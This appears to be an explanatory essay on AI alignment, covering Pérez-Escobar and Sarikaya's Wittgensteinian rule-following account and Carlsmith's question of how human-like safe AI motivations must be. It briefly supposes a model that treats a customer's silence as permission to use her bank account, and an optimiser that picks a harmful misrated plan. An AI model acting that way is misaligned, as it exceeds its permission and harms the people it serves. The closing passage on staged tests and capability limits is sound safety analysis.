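In *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment* (2024), José Antonio Pérez-Escobar and Deniz Sarikaya argue that the rule-following problem lies at the core of the alignment problem, and that developers can reduce the alignment problem if they understand it this way. On their reading of the later Wittgenstein, symbols have no unequivocal meaning in themselves, but people use language and mathematics in regular ways because communities regulate how their members use them.

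Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya therefore recommend starting from what keeps people aligned with one another. Someone whose boss asks her to clear her desk by noon doesn't throw her passport away with the old envelopes. Her upbringing, the usual purpose of such requests and the likely reaction of her colleagues rule that out, even though the words don't. They propose that developers identify factors like these and control for them when assembling training data or writing fixed safeguards. They add that techniques AI safety researchers already use successfully are consistent with this approach.

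The proposal fits some evidence from training. Kutasov and colleagues got much better results from examples in which a model explained its choices than from the choices alone, and explaining oneself is one way people regulate each other. But developers found these techniques without drawing on Wittgenstein, and other theories fit them too. A better test would be to choose two sets of training data of the same size, one using the proposed categories and one without them, and compare how the resulting models behave in unfamiliar situations. How closely the model's reactions resemble ours would also matter.

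### How different can a system's concepts be?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from advanced AI, asks how much of this resemblance AI systems need to be safe. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he considers the worry that they will be "too alien to be safe". On this view, machine learning produces a complicated set of strange drives that happen to earn high rewards in training but may lead to disaster once systems become more powerful or meet unfamiliar conditions. Carlsmith takes the worry seriously, but he thinks a system with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter.

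A calculator that computed a function like quus would not strictly be an adding machine, but an accountant could safely use it if it departed from addition only for numbers with a trillion digits, rather than at 57. The same goes for concepts that bear more directly on safety, such as permission. If a model's concept of permission differs from ours only over whether a cat can give permission to enter a kitchen, the difference will probably never matter to the company that uses the model. But if the model counts a customer's silence as permission, it may cause harm on the first day it has access to her bank account, even if it agrees with us in every other case.

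How much difference is tolerable also depends on what the system does with its concepts. Suppose a model wrongly rates one plan in a million above all the sound ones. If it considers 100 plans and picks the one it rates highest, the chance that it picks a bad one is about 1 in 10,000. If it searches ten million plans, it will find about ten bad ones on average and almost certainly choose one of them. A small mismatch that is harmless in an assistant carrying out ordinary instructions could therefore be dangerous in a system that searches a huge number of options for the highest-scoring one.

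Carlsmith's approach is more manageable than excluding every quus-like alternative, because researchers can concentrate on situations where a mistake would be serious. Some of these, such as a request to move money, are easy to stage. Others involve powers that nobody would give an untested system, so researchers have to rely on simulations, what they can learn from the weights, and limits on what the system can do.
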